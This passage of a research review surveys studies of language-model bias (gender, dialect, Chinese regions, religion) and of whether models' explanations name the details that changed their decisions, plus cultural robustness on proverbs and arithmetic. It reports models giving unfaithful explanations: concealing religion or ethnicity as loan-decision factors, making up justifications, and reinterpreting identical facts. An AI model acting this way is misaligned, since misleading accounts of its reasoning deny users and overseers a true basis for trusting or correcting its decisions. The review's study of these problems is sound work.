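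The written recommendations depended even more on the descriptions. In the full study, they contained more words for warmth when the candidate was a woman and more words for assertiveness when the candidate was a man. In the smaller experiment, the name line had a detectable effect on only one of 16 measures of such words, and that effect went against the stereotype. The models were largely repeating or extending the language of the résumé, so comparing only the finished recommendations would have led readers to attribute the differences to the name by mistake.

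### Who gets the blame

Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, varied the genders of both people in a conflict. They used 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were at fault. GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions, covering every combination of man and woman for the poster and the other person. Four models then judged whether the poster was to blame.

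Changing one person's gender changed between 5.2% (Llama 3.1 70B) and 19.1% (Qwen 32B) of verdicts, and 64% to 73% of those changes favoured the woman. On repeated runs, GPT-5 mini gave its most common verdict 90% to 93% of the time, so chance could account for much of the 10.7% of its verdicts that changed, but chance would not explain why 73% of those changes favoured women.

The effect was larger when the woman was the other person in the conflict. Making the poster a woman lowered the odds that the poster would be blamed by 9% to 52%, depending on the model. Making the other person a woman multiplied those odds by 2.7 to 9.2. One male poster had refused to move near his partner's university because of the rent and the student debt. All four models cleared him when the partner was a boyfriend, but three blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend.

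Verdicts changed less than a reader might expect from these odds, because most of the posts are clear-cut. If the odds of blame are 1 to 1,000, multiplying them by nine will rarely change the outcome. Across all comparisons, flips in a woman's favour exceeded flips against her by 1.7 to 5.2 percentage points.

This fits a known stereotype fairly well. Psychologists have long found that people rate women more favourably than men on social and moral qualities, a pattern they call the "women are wonderful" effect. When Sharma and colleagues had the models rate the other person in the conflict, sympathy scores were 0.4 to 0.5 points out of 10 higher for a woman than for a man in the same position. The models also rated her as more reasonable, more harmed and slightly less in control of the situation. These ratings came from separate requests, so they don't establish why the verdicts changed.

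### Why the direction differs

Differences between models explain only part of the disagreement. DeepSeek models leaned towards women when scoring Japanese résumés, towards men when estimating salaries as a recruiter, and against women in triage. The model versions and languages differed between these tests, and so did the questions. Unlike a score, which is a judgement of merit, a salary estimate can also be a prediction of pay. Since men earn more than comparable women in the labour market, a model could reproduce that gap without rating the woman as less able. A woman would still lose money if an employer used the estimate to make her an offer.

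A stereotype of women as warm but less assertive could produce some of these opposite results, by winning them sympathy in a quarrel but lowering their estimated pay. It doesn't explain the Japanese scores, where female names helped even in applications for management.

The results also depend on which cue is changed. Hoffstedde and colleagues changed only the first name, while most of Keita and colleagues' comparisons also changed the descriptions. When only the name line changed, GPT-4o-mini's preference for men disappeared. Keita and colleagues note a similar disagreement among earlier hiring studies. In one, a GPT model that scored about 361,000 résumés rated women higher and Black men lower. In another, three models that match résumés to jobs favoured female-associated names in only 11.1% of cases.

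Whether a model passes a bias test can depend on the type of text it has to write. In *Position*, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) had Qwen2.5 7B write about men and women described as Christian or Muslim. For every group, stereotyped words appeared in more than 5% of its story continuations but less than 5% of its personnel memos. An auditor with a 5% limit would fail the model on stories and pass it on memos. This measure counts stereotyped words, not the gap between groups, so it gives little evidence of who was treated worse. But the results undermine any claim, based on one kind of prompt, that a model is or isn't biased in general.

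### African American English

Changing the dialect of a question alters much more of the text than changing a name. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 4,183 test questions from Standard American English into African American English, following 11 grammatical features of the dialect. Native speakers rated a sample of the conversions 8 out of 10 for realism on average. Seven models answered both versions.

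All seven models did worse on the African American English version in every subject group. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 71.1% in social science, from 80.4% to 68.7% in the humanities and from 82.1% to 74.5% in science and mathematics. On logic puzzles it fell only from 63.8% to 62.0%.

Zhou and colleagues found that the explanations were also easier to read when the question was in African American English, scoring between 4.6 and 11.2 points higher on a standard readability formula based on the length of sentences and words. These explanations also contained more pronouns, positive words and words about social relations, and they expressed less certainty. When the models answered 100 of the questions ten times each, their choice of answer varied more in African American English. The meaning of the explanations varied only slightly more, with GPT-4 Turbo's average similarity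 falling from 0.89 to 0.87.

The loss of accuracy may come from too little training text in the dialect rather than a belief about the people who speak it. A model that has seen less of a dialect will misread it more often and answer less consistently. Prompts that drew attention to the dialect narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's gap from 10.7 points to 6.9, which fits this explanation. The simpler and friendlier tone looks more like an assumption about the reader, but the model might just be copying the question's style.

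A control, such as a standard-English paraphrase that changes just as much of the text, would help separate these possibilities, but Zhou and colleagues did not include one. When they converted questions back to standard English, they found that 93.7% of the meaning was preserved. If that means about 6% of the questions had changed in meaning, faulty conversion could explain many of the smaller drops but not a 14-point drop. The models are also old, so the gap may be smaller today.

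Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hofmann and co-workers in which models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English. Job suggestions are better evidence of a stereotype than wrong answers to factual questions, because a model can get a factual question wrong by misreading the dialect, while a job suggestion has no correct answer.

### Chinese regions

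The closest match with human stereotypes comes from a study of regional bias. In *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, Di, Yang and colleagues (July 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on all 34 of China's provincial-level regions. They first asked each model to rate its "default impression" of each region's residents from 1 to 5 on eight traits. Four traits measured warmth, such as friendliness, and four measured competence, such as intelligence.

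GLM-5.2 gave people from Beijing 5.0 for capability and 2.5 for caring, while people from Xizang (Tibet) got 2.7 and 4.3. Human stereotypes often show the same trade-off, with groups seen as more able also seen as colder. Warmth and competence were negatively correlated in all six models, though the correlation in GPT-5.4 was weak enough to be due to chance. The models also tended to rate people from regions with larger economies as more competent, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, and they largely agreed on which regions rank high.

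To test whether the models would act on the impressions they gave when asked, Di and colleagues had them choose between two people who differed only in their region, in nine situations such as picking a student for an exchange programme or a partner for a project. They compared every pair of regions in both orders, so that a habit of choosing the first person would cancel out. In 20 of the 54 combinations of model and situation, the model chose the person from one region in every comparison that included that region, and never chose the person from another.

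The forced choice can make the preference look stronger than it is, because the model must pick someone even if the two people seem equal, and a tiny but steady preference is enough to decide every choice. Some questions also call for a prediction. A person from Beijing may be more likely than one from Xizang to work as a university professor, so choosing the person from Beijing could be correct. That defence doesn't work for the question of whom to trust with an important matter, where the models still consistently preferred some regions even though the prompt gave both people the same ability and record.

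### What else a swap changes

A name can suggest a person's education, income and age as well as their gender and ethnicity, and "Mrs." also indicates that a woman is married. Hoffstedde and colleagues chose their names from records of children born in Japan between 2008 and 2022. The oldest of those children are now about 18, much younger than an experienced finance manager would be. If the women's names sound younger or more fashionable than the men's, part of the 0.162 points could be due to age.

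Using many names helps only with the quirks of individual names. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 full names for each combination of gender and ethnic group, but if the names common in one group also suggest a lower income, using more of them won't remove that effect. The models may also fail to recognise the identity the tester intended. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the ethnic group, the models were right almost every time for the Black, Asian, Arab and Hispanic versions, but only 48% of the time for the Native American ones and 8% for the White ones. A small difference between two groups means little if the models couldn't identify one of them.

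Gender is harder to swap cleanly in stories than in résumés. Changing one partner's gender turns a different-sex couple into a same-sex couple, or the reverse, so the boyfriend and girlfriend in the university example differ in more than gender. Sharma and colleagues repeated their analysis on the 6,855 posts that were clearly not about romance. Making the other person a woman still raised the odds of blame in all four models, by a factor of 2.1 to 4.2, compared with 2.7 to 9.2 in the original analysis. The effect of the poster's own gender remained significant in three of the four models.

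A rewritten story can also become less believable, for instance if it depends on what people expect of a mother or a father. Human raters gave the rewritten posts an average of 4.2 out of 5 for naturalness across 100 posts. This suggests that most of them sound natural, but the average doesn't show whether the odd-sounding ones tend to have a woman in one particular role.

A small average can hide a large effect on one person. The Japanese scores were whole numbers, so an average gain of 0.162 could mean that about one candidate in six gained a full point and the others gained nothing. For a candidate just below the cut-off, that point decides whether they get an interview. Group statistics can also hide the triage bias. DeepSeek had the strongest lean against women of the five models, but it was among the fairest when judged by hospital admissions. Among patients it placed at the same urgency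 level, the shares of men and women later admitted differed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

Salary estimates varied even more from person to person. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a recruiter, estimated salaries $899 higher on average for the male version of a résumé, but the effect size of 0.30 implies that this gap had a standard deviation of about $3,000 across résumés. So some women's estimates were lower by several times the average gap, while others were higher than the men's. With only one estimate for each version, we can't tell which gaps would persist if the prompts were repeated. Keita and colleagues repeated identical prompts for only eight résumés and one model.

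## Do explanations name the detail that changed the decision?

Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version of a loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In the rejection, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem. In the approval, it decided that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It did not cite religion as a reason in either reply. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of a factor that shifts a model's decisions without appearing among its stated reasons.

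The difference within this pair could be due to chance, because the model answered each version only once. But across 2,500 applications, the model approved the versions with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, a gap that chance would produce about once in a million tries. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the replies where the decision flipped.

### Searching for unstated factors

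Most audits of gender and names start from a detail the researchers chose, but here a language model proposes the details. Software sorts the applications into ten groups by content and takes three from each. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 and lists factors that might sway a biased person, with instructions for adding each one to an application or removing it. GPT-4.1-mini then writes the paired versions. Another model inspects a sample of the pairs and rejects a factor if more than a quarter of the sampled pairs changed something else that could affect the decision. This check removed 235 of 556 factors. Résumé length was one of them, because the longer résumés also listed more achievements.

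The model being tested then reasons about each version and decides. McNemar's test, with a significance threshold corrected for the number of factors, checks whether decisions that flip between versions mostly flip in one direction. GPT-5-mini checks whether the reasoning in the flipped pairs uses the factor as a justification, which doesn't include merely repeating a fact from the application. The researchers drop any factor that the model cites in more than 30% of either these replies or its replies to unedited applications. They call each remaining factor an unverbalised bias.

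They applied the method to seven models and three tasks, using 1,336 résumés, 2,500 invented loan applications and 1,500 invented university applications. It produced 52 results, although some are for the same factor tested in different ways, such as by changing either a first name or a pronoun. The average shift was 3.4 percentage points, with a range of 1.5 to 6.0. The table shows six of the results.

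| Model and task | Version favoured | Shift in acceptance | Factor cited when the decision flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Ethnic minority | 6.0 points | 1.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B, loans | Formal tone | 4.4 points | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, admissions | Woman | 4.3 points | 10.9% |
| QwQ-32B, hiring | Fluent in Spanish | 4.0 points | 11.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority religion | 3.7 points | 12.4% |
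| Gemma 3 12B, loans | Flawless English | 3.5 points | 1.0% |

The models often interpreted the same fact differently in the two versions. One loan application came from a janitor with an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that the income was implausible for a janitor and suggested fraud. When it described him as African American, the model described the same income as strong and approved the loan.

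Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair. An employer might reasonably value Spanish, for example, even if the job description didn't ask for it. To test whether the models valued language skills in general, the researchers tried French, German and Mandarin on four other models. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German had little effect. This suggests that the models were responding partly to the ethnic background that Spanish implies, but each comparison used only 200 pairs, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

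### Factors the models did cite

Many of the largest shifts came from factors that the models cited openly. Acceptance was 20 points higher when a candidate's address was in the employer's city rather than a distant country, and the model cited location in every pair where the decision changed. Good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points in hiring, where the model cited it in 79% of replies, but by only 2 to 5 points in loans, where the models rarely cited it. A model may therefore disclose a factor in one task and leave it out in another. The hidden effects are small partly because the method removes any factor that a model discusses openly.

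Grok 4.1 Fast was the most open about race of the seven models, discussing it in 67.5% of its replies to unedited university applications, compared with 6.0% for GPT-4.1. In one reply, it inferred from the name Shanice that the applicant probably belonged to an underrepresented minority, and counted this in her favour because it "adds diversity value". In loan decisions, it sometimes noted an applicant's background but called it irrelevant.

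The method counts a factor as cited even when the explanation dismisses it as irrelevant. If a model called religion irrelevant while religion was shifting its decisions, the method would exclude the case, although that explanation would be more misleading than one that didn't mention religion. The 30% filter therefore separates factors a model discusses from those it doesn't, which isn't quite the same as separating faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

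Training a model to reason at length did not make it more likely to mention these factors. QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct share a base model, but only QwQ had training that rewards correct answers after long reasoning. In the loan task, each had three unverbalised biases, and the filter removed 97% of the significant factors for both. In contrast, when Chua and Evans earlier planted an obvious cue, such as a professor's suggested answer, reasoning models acknowledged its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for other models. A planted cue is probably easier for a model to recognise and report than a slight preference for formal writing.

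### Chance, the checker and the threshold

The study did not rerun identical prompts to measure how often decisions flip by chance, which makes the citation rates harder to interpret. Decisions flipped in 5% to 20% of pairs. Suppose they flip in 20%, and the factor shifts acceptance by 3 percentage points. Then 11.5% of pairs flip one way and 8.5% the other, so the factor may cause as few as 3 of every 20 flips. A model that cited the factor in exactly those cases would cite it in 15% of flipped pairs, and the method would wrongly classify the factor as hidden.

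Chance can't explain the strongest results. In Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions, the reported shift and probability for ethnicity imply about 150 flips in 1,490 pairs, roughly 120 of them favouring the minority applicant. Ethnicity must then account for about 60% of the flips, but the model cited it in 1.7%.

The 95% confidence intervals for 17 of the 52 shifts include zero, which makes the evidence look weaker than it is. The formula treats the two versions as unrelated groups of applicants even though they are paired, and this generally makes the intervals too wide.

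GPT-5-mini's judgement of whether a model cited a factor matched the consensus of two human annotators in 84 of 100 cases. It more often reported a citation that the annotators did not see than missed one that they did, so its errors probably caused the method to miss some unverbalised biases rather than report false ones. In another test, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants and either conceal or state the preference. The method detected 34 of 40 concealed preferences and excluded all 40 stated ones. However, the concealed instructions were to always approve one group and always reject the other, which is much easier to detect than a shift of 3 points.

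The choice of a 30% threshold makes little difference for most factors. Among the factors that caused any flips, 55.5% had a citation rate above 50%, and 25.3% had a rate of 10% or less. Only 8.2% had a rate between 20% and 40%, where a modest change in the threshold could matter. All six results in the table would also pass a threshold of 15%.

### The same answer to opposite questions

The order of the names in a question can also change a model's answer without being mentioned in its explanation. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 runs. The explanation in one run was that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. By that reasoning, the answer should be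 yes when the two names are swapped, but the model answered no to the swapped question in 126 of 200 runs. The explanation in one of those runs was that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

The researchers built 4,834 pairs of this kind about places, books, films, songs and people, and asked each question ten times. They flagged a pair when three conditions held:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
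- Across all questions of that type, its answers leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
- The question it answered less accurately was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

| Model | Pairs flagged | Model | Pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
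| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base model | 3.25% | DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, long reasoning | 0.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short reasoning | 0.04% |

More reasoning slightly increased the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model often declined to answer for lack of information when it had a small reasoning budget, but sometimes made up reasons to answer yes or no when it had a large one.

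Sampling noise explains only a minority of the flagged pairs. When the researchers collected 100 answers to each question for eight of the steadier models, an average of 76% of the pairs still met the conditions. Ambiguous questions are a bigger concern for the low rates. A human annotator judged 2% of the pairs ambiguous even after filtering, and nine of the 16 rates in the table are below 2%. In a control with 2,650 new pairs of places, the researchers removed one source of ambiguity by comparing north and south only for places at nearly the same longitude, and east and west only for places at nearly the same latitude. The rate was still 9.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 4.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o.

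Faulty recall is harder to rule out. A model may give one release date for a film when the question names it first and another when the question names it second. It could be choosing a date to fit its answer, or the wording could be affecting which date it recalls. Among the eight models with at least 30 flagged pairs, a median of 52% of those pairs had different facts but the same argument. The researchers suspect that the models chose facts to fit their answers, because the facts were right for one question and wrong for the other. But they flagged only pairs where accuracy differed greatly between the two questions, so that pattern would be common whatever the cause.

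The cases where the model kept its facts but changed its argument, as with the river and the salt flat, are better evidence. They made up a median of 18% of the flagged pairs. Llama 3.3 70B's internal state while reading the prompt also predicted about two thirds of the variation in how often it said yes to different types of question. This suggests that the model leans toward an answer before it starts to reason. But this figure comes from the best of many layers and positions, and a prediction doesn't prove that the lean caused the answers.

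Newer models are still biased towards particular forms of answer, such as a certain word or position. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports at least one measurable bias of this kind in each of the 23 model configurations tested, including Claude Opus 5. The study measured answers to moral dilemmas, but not whether the explanations disclosed the bias.

### Comparing influence with mention

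*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) measures how much each detail of a question influences a model's answer and how often the model's explanations mention that detail. In the paper's opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 runs. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it preferred the older candidate, now a woman, in 70% of runs. Its explanations often cited age and skills but never gender.

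To measure a detail's effect, they compare the probability $P(y)$ of each answer to the original question with its probability $P'(y)$ after the edit, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_y P'(y)\,\ln\frac{P'(y)}{P(y)}$$

The result is 0 if the edit changes nothing. For the nursing question, it is

$$0.70\,\ln\frac{0.70}{0.26} + 0.30\,\ln\frac{0.30}{0.74} \approx 0.42$$

When a detail can be edited in several ways, the researchers average the results. They also calculate the share of the model's explanations that imply the detail mattered, which is 0 for gender here. A question's faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measures across its details. Because each question has few details, a statistical model pools information from similar questions to make the estimates more stable.

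One question describes a rich man and a low-income man volunteering at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The model must say which man is generally incompetent or answer that this can't be determined.

| Detail | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: mentioned | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: mentioned | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: mentioned |
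|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% | 0.03 | 55% |
| The event | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Each man's wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% | 0.03 | 10% |

GPT-4o scored −0.34 because it always mentioned a detail with little effect and never mentioned the one with the largest effect. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 although it also almost never mentioned wealth, so a model can score high despite a serious omission. Claude scored 0.45, but none of the three details had much effect on its answers, so the score is weak evidence about its explanations.

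The unstated effect of mentioning the men's wealth was mostly to make the answers more cautious. All three models nearly always answered that the question couldn't be determined, and the GPT models attributed this to ambiguity. Removing the men's wealth made the question no less ambiguous, but both GPT models then often chose the man who asked for help. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the models more careful when a question mentions social status. In another edit, which swapped the men's wealth, GPT-3.5 chose the man asking for help more than twice as often when he was rich, contrary to the usual stereotype.

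On 30 questions about social bias, the average scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical exam questions, they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. The intervals are too wide to rank the models. On the medical questions, for example, GPT-3.5's interval is 0.18 to 0.77 and Claude's is 0.01 to 0.59.

A low score on a medical question may also reflect overlapping evidence. If two symptoms point to the same diagnosis, removing one may not change the answer even though the model used both. In one question, a patient collapses at cheerleading practice, refuses food and insists that she is fat. Claude nearly always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, but removing either had little effect on its answer. It never mentioned that she was alert and oriented, which had the largest effect. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that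 their method can fail when details are related, and they propose changing several at once.

### Incomplete or misleading?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation is a summary, so a missing factor may make it incomplete rather than unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) also accepts that a model need not put every internal computation into words, but warns that persuasive reasoning invites unwarranted trust.

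In the loan case, the debt ratio may well have influenced both decisions, but it was identical in both applications, so it can't explain why they differed. Reading only the rejection would mislead a bank employee into concluding that the applicant needed less debt, when a different sentence about religion might have been enough. Even if the explanation is only incomplete, it omits the information the employee would need to notice the problem.

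### What an explanation can still be used for

A tester can check the specific detail that a stated reason names. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to choose among several films or people and say what was missing from a rejected option's profile. In a pilot, about 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile did contain the fact. Where the fact was missing, Rastogi added a sentence supplying it and asked again. With three models and four options, this moved the choice to the edited option more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length did (odds ratio 3.57, 95% interval 1.54 to 8.26). The difference was not significant with three other models, or with six options.

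Rastogi's study also shows that software can misread an explanation. In 17.1% of the responses that could be checked, an early rule for extracting the model's choice returned the option the model had just rejected. Using that rule would have raised the number of significant results from four to six.

An explanation can also expose a bad argument. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every positive whole number $n$ for which $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has positive whole-number solutions. It tried one example with $n = 2$, which failed, then wrote that "careful examination" ruled out every larger $n$. Its answer, $n = 1$, was correct but unproved. When the researchers showed the step to the same model in a separate conversation, it identified the step as invalid. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues conclude that reasoning text is more useful for rejecting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones. A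 bank that finds religion among the reasons for a rejection should investigate, but religion may have played a part even if the explanation doesn't mention it.

Models can also be asked to write an edit to the input that would change their own decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at this. Prompting with rationales made the edits smaller and closer to the evidence people would choose, but less likely to change the decision, so even an edit that looks sensible has to be run on the model to check its effect.

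*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a way to train models to name the details that change their decisions. The training software inserts a detail into a prompt, checks whether the decision changes, and rewards the model for mentioning the detail if and only if the decision changes. The reward depends on a single pair of outputs, so if the decision changes by chance, the software rewards the model for citing a detail that had no effect.

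## Are sayings and problems from different cultures handled equally well?

Models do not yet handle sayings and problems from different cultures equally well, and the size of the gap depends heavily on the task. Models explain proverbs from some languages far worse than English ones. But when researchers change only the names, food and money in a school arithmetic problem, accuracy usually falls by one to three points, and it barely changes for the best 2026 models.

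Proverbs and arithmetic problems suit this test because their cultural details can change while much of their content stays the same. *Are Multilingual LLMs Culturally-Diverse Reasoners?* (Liu, Koto and colleagues, 2023) pairs the English proverb "the apple doesn't fall far from the tree" with an Indonesian counterpart, "bamboo shoots are not far from the clump". Both mean that children resemble their parents. Similarly, 12 gift bags at 2 dollars each cost 24 dollars, whether the dollars are American or Surinamese. Arithmetic gives a cleaner comparison because the answer is the same, but proverbs require more cultural knowledge.

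### Explaining proverbs in 30 language varieties

*WISDOM* covers far more sayings than the society pairs in the proverb-pair test, with 39,838 proverbs in 12 languages and 18 regional varieties. Native speakers wrote or checked an English explanation for each. Seven models had three tasks:

- explain a proverb in one English sentence
- assign it to one of 20 categories, such as "Luck & Chance"
- name a proverb in another language with the same meaning.

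Native speakers rated some of the explanations from 1 (unusable) to 5 (flawless), and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale of 0 to 1. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.79, GPT-5.4 0.70, DeepSeek V4 Flash 0.64 and Claude Haiku 4.5 0.55. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.24 and 0.31. A score of 0.24 is just under 2 on the original scale, the rating for literal translations and wrong cultural contexts.

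The differences between languages were even larger. These figures are averages over all seven models.

| Language or variety | Rating of explanations | Correct category |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.77 | 45% |
| English | 0.75 | 36% |
| Mandarin | 0.67 | 40% |
| Egyptian Arabic | 0.65 | 31% |
| Luxembourgish | 0.43 | 27% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 0.34 | 12% |
| Mauritanian Arabic | 0.22 | 14% |
| Hindi | 0.17 | 6% |
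| Kashmiri | 0.10 | 7% |

Each rating covers only about ten proverbs, so the gap between Italian and English isn't meaningful. Reviewers also rated proverbs from their own language, so a severe reviewer would make that language look harder than it is. But severity can't explain the largest gaps. When software compared the models' explanations with reference explanations for 100 proverbs per language variety, the average similarity was 0.55 for English and 0.17 for Hindi.

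The Hindi result is odd for a language with hundreds of millions of speakers and far more written text than Mauritanian Arabic. The models chose the right category for 6% of the Hindi proverbs, and guessing among 20 categories would give about 5%. The models may not have learned these proverbs, but the scores would look much the same if some proverbs in the data were paired with the wrong reference explanations and categories. A second Hindi speaker could check this by rating the models' explanations without seeing the references.

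The best model chose the right category only 35% of the time. However, when a second annotator categorised samples from nine of the varieties, the two annotators agreed on only 56% of the proverbs on average. Many proverbs fit several categories, so a perfect score isn't realistic.

Models did worst at naming an equivalent proverb, and none matched the reference wording more than 1.4% of the time. This figure understates their ability. For a Mandarin saying that one shouldn't accept a reward without having earned it, the French reference was "On n'a rien pour rien". Gemini 3 Flash answered "On n'a rien sans rien", which has the same meaning but fails an exact match. Annotators checking which proverbs were equivalent agreed with each other in 59% to 97% of cases, depending on the variety. A fairer test would let native speakers accept any real saying with the right meaning.

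### Proverbs in conversation

People usually hear a proverb in a conversation, which gives clues to its meaning. Liu and colleagues put 2,313 proverbs from six languages into short conversations and had models choose between two interpretations. They also tested whether the models could supply the last word of each proverb. Models that completed more proverbs were not reliably better at interpreting them. Knowing a proverb's wording helped in English but not consistently in Chinese. These were 2023 models, but *CultureForest* (2026) reports a similar gap between knowing a culture's norms and reasoning with them, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks the knowledge.

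In *MasalBench* (Kalhor and Bahrak, 2026), eight models were much better at identifying the meaning of Persian proverbs than at matching them to English equivalents. Given a two-line dialogue and four possible meanings, each model chose correctly in 90% to 94% of 1,000 questions. When choosing which of two English proverbs was equivalent to a Persian one, they were right in only 65% to 79% of 700 questions.

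The gap is wider after correcting for guessing, which gives 25% on the first task and 50% on the second. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 1, the models scored 0.87 to 0.92 with a dialogue and 0.29 to 0.59 on the English equivalents.

The two tasks differ in more than context. In the second, the wrong option was designed to resemble the Persian proverb in its wording, tone or imagery, which would mislead a model that matches sayings by their images. The dialogues may also have given away the answer, since Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of them along with the answer options, and a reader can often tell what someone means from the situation alone. Asking the same questions without the proverb would show how much the models relied on it.

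### School arithmetic in other settings

In *Lost in Cultural Translation*, Karim, Karim and colleagues (2026) adapted 1,198 problems from GSM8K, a set of school math word problems in English, for Haiti, Moldova, Pakistan, the Solomon Islands, Somalia and Suriname. They replaced names, foods, currencies, places and family terms but kept the numbers. The problems remained in English, apart from some local words. Each of 14 models answered every problem three times and passed a problem only if all three answers were right.

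The average drop ranged from 1.8 points for Haiti to 2.5 for Somalia. For seven of the models, the table shows the number of countries where McNemar's test gave a p-value below 0.05.

| Model | Accuracy on original | Smallest drop | Largest drop | Significant drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 0.3 points | 1.1 points | 0 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94% | 1.8 points | 2.9 points | 6 of 6 |
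| ChatGPT-4o | 93% | 0.7 points | 2.0 points | 3 of 6 |
| Mistral Large | 92% | 1.7 points | 4.6 points | 6 of 6 |
| Mistral Saba | 87% | 0.3 points | 1.3 points | 0 of 6 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 77% | 1.7 points | 6.3 points | 1 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 3.5 points | 5.9 points | 6 of 6 |

Of the 84 comparisons, 51 were significant, when chance would produce about four. With a Bonferroni correction for 84 tests, 18 would remain significant. The adaptation therefore had a small but real effect on several models.

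The scoring rule may also enlarge the gap. A model with a 98% chance of solving any problem on a single try will get all three tries right 94.1% of the time. At 97%, it will do so 91.3% of the time, so a one-point loss per try becomes a loss of almost three points.

Karim and colleagues suggest that Mistral Saba did well on the Pakistani problems because its training data included South Asian and Middle Eastern sources. But its accuracy fell by only 0.3 points on the Haitian problems too, so regional training isn't needed to explain the Pakistani result.

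*Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free* (Tomar, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025) adapted the full GSM8K test set of 1,319 problems to India, China, Korea, Japan and a mixed African setting, and tested six open models with five styles of prompt. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest average drop in accuracy, 13 points on the African version, and many of its drops were significant. But most of that 13-point drop came from one prompt, with which accuracy fell from 77% to 33%. The average drop with the other four was about 5 points.

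A collapse under a single prompt looks more like a problem with answer format than with African names. The plain prompt also led to a low score on the American problems, where Gemma 2 9B scored 9% with it and 75% when given one worked example.

Tomar and colleagues describe Gemma 3 27B as robust to cultural change, although its average accuracy fell by about 11 points on the Indian version, again mainly because of one prompt. On the other four versions, its average accuracy changed by at most 1.3 points, and it rose on three of them. Mixtral 8x7B was steadier, with average drops of 0.6 to 2.7 points.

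### Adaptations that change the problem

Some adapted problems change more than the original's setting. In one GSM8K problem, Tom gives his wife an anniversary getaway, with plane tickets at $5,000 each, and the expected answer includes two tickets. In the Solomon Islands version, Mary gives a "tambu man (father-in-law)" a Christmas getaway. GPT-4o counted one ticket, which Karim and colleagues treat as a failure to understand an unfamiliar family term. But the prompt translates the term, and people are less likely to go on holiday with a father-in-law than with a wife. The word "they" later in the problem suggests two travellers, but counting one ticket is still understandable.

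Other changes affected the typography. The Surinamese version of a party problem has ". 75 gift bags" and "1 / 4 of attendees", with spaces that the original doesn't have. A Haitian version gives a price as "HTG .1", and GPT-4o read it as 1 gourde instead of 0.1. Karim and colleagues attribute the misreading to how rarely people use decimals with gourdes, but a model could also overlook a detached decimal point.

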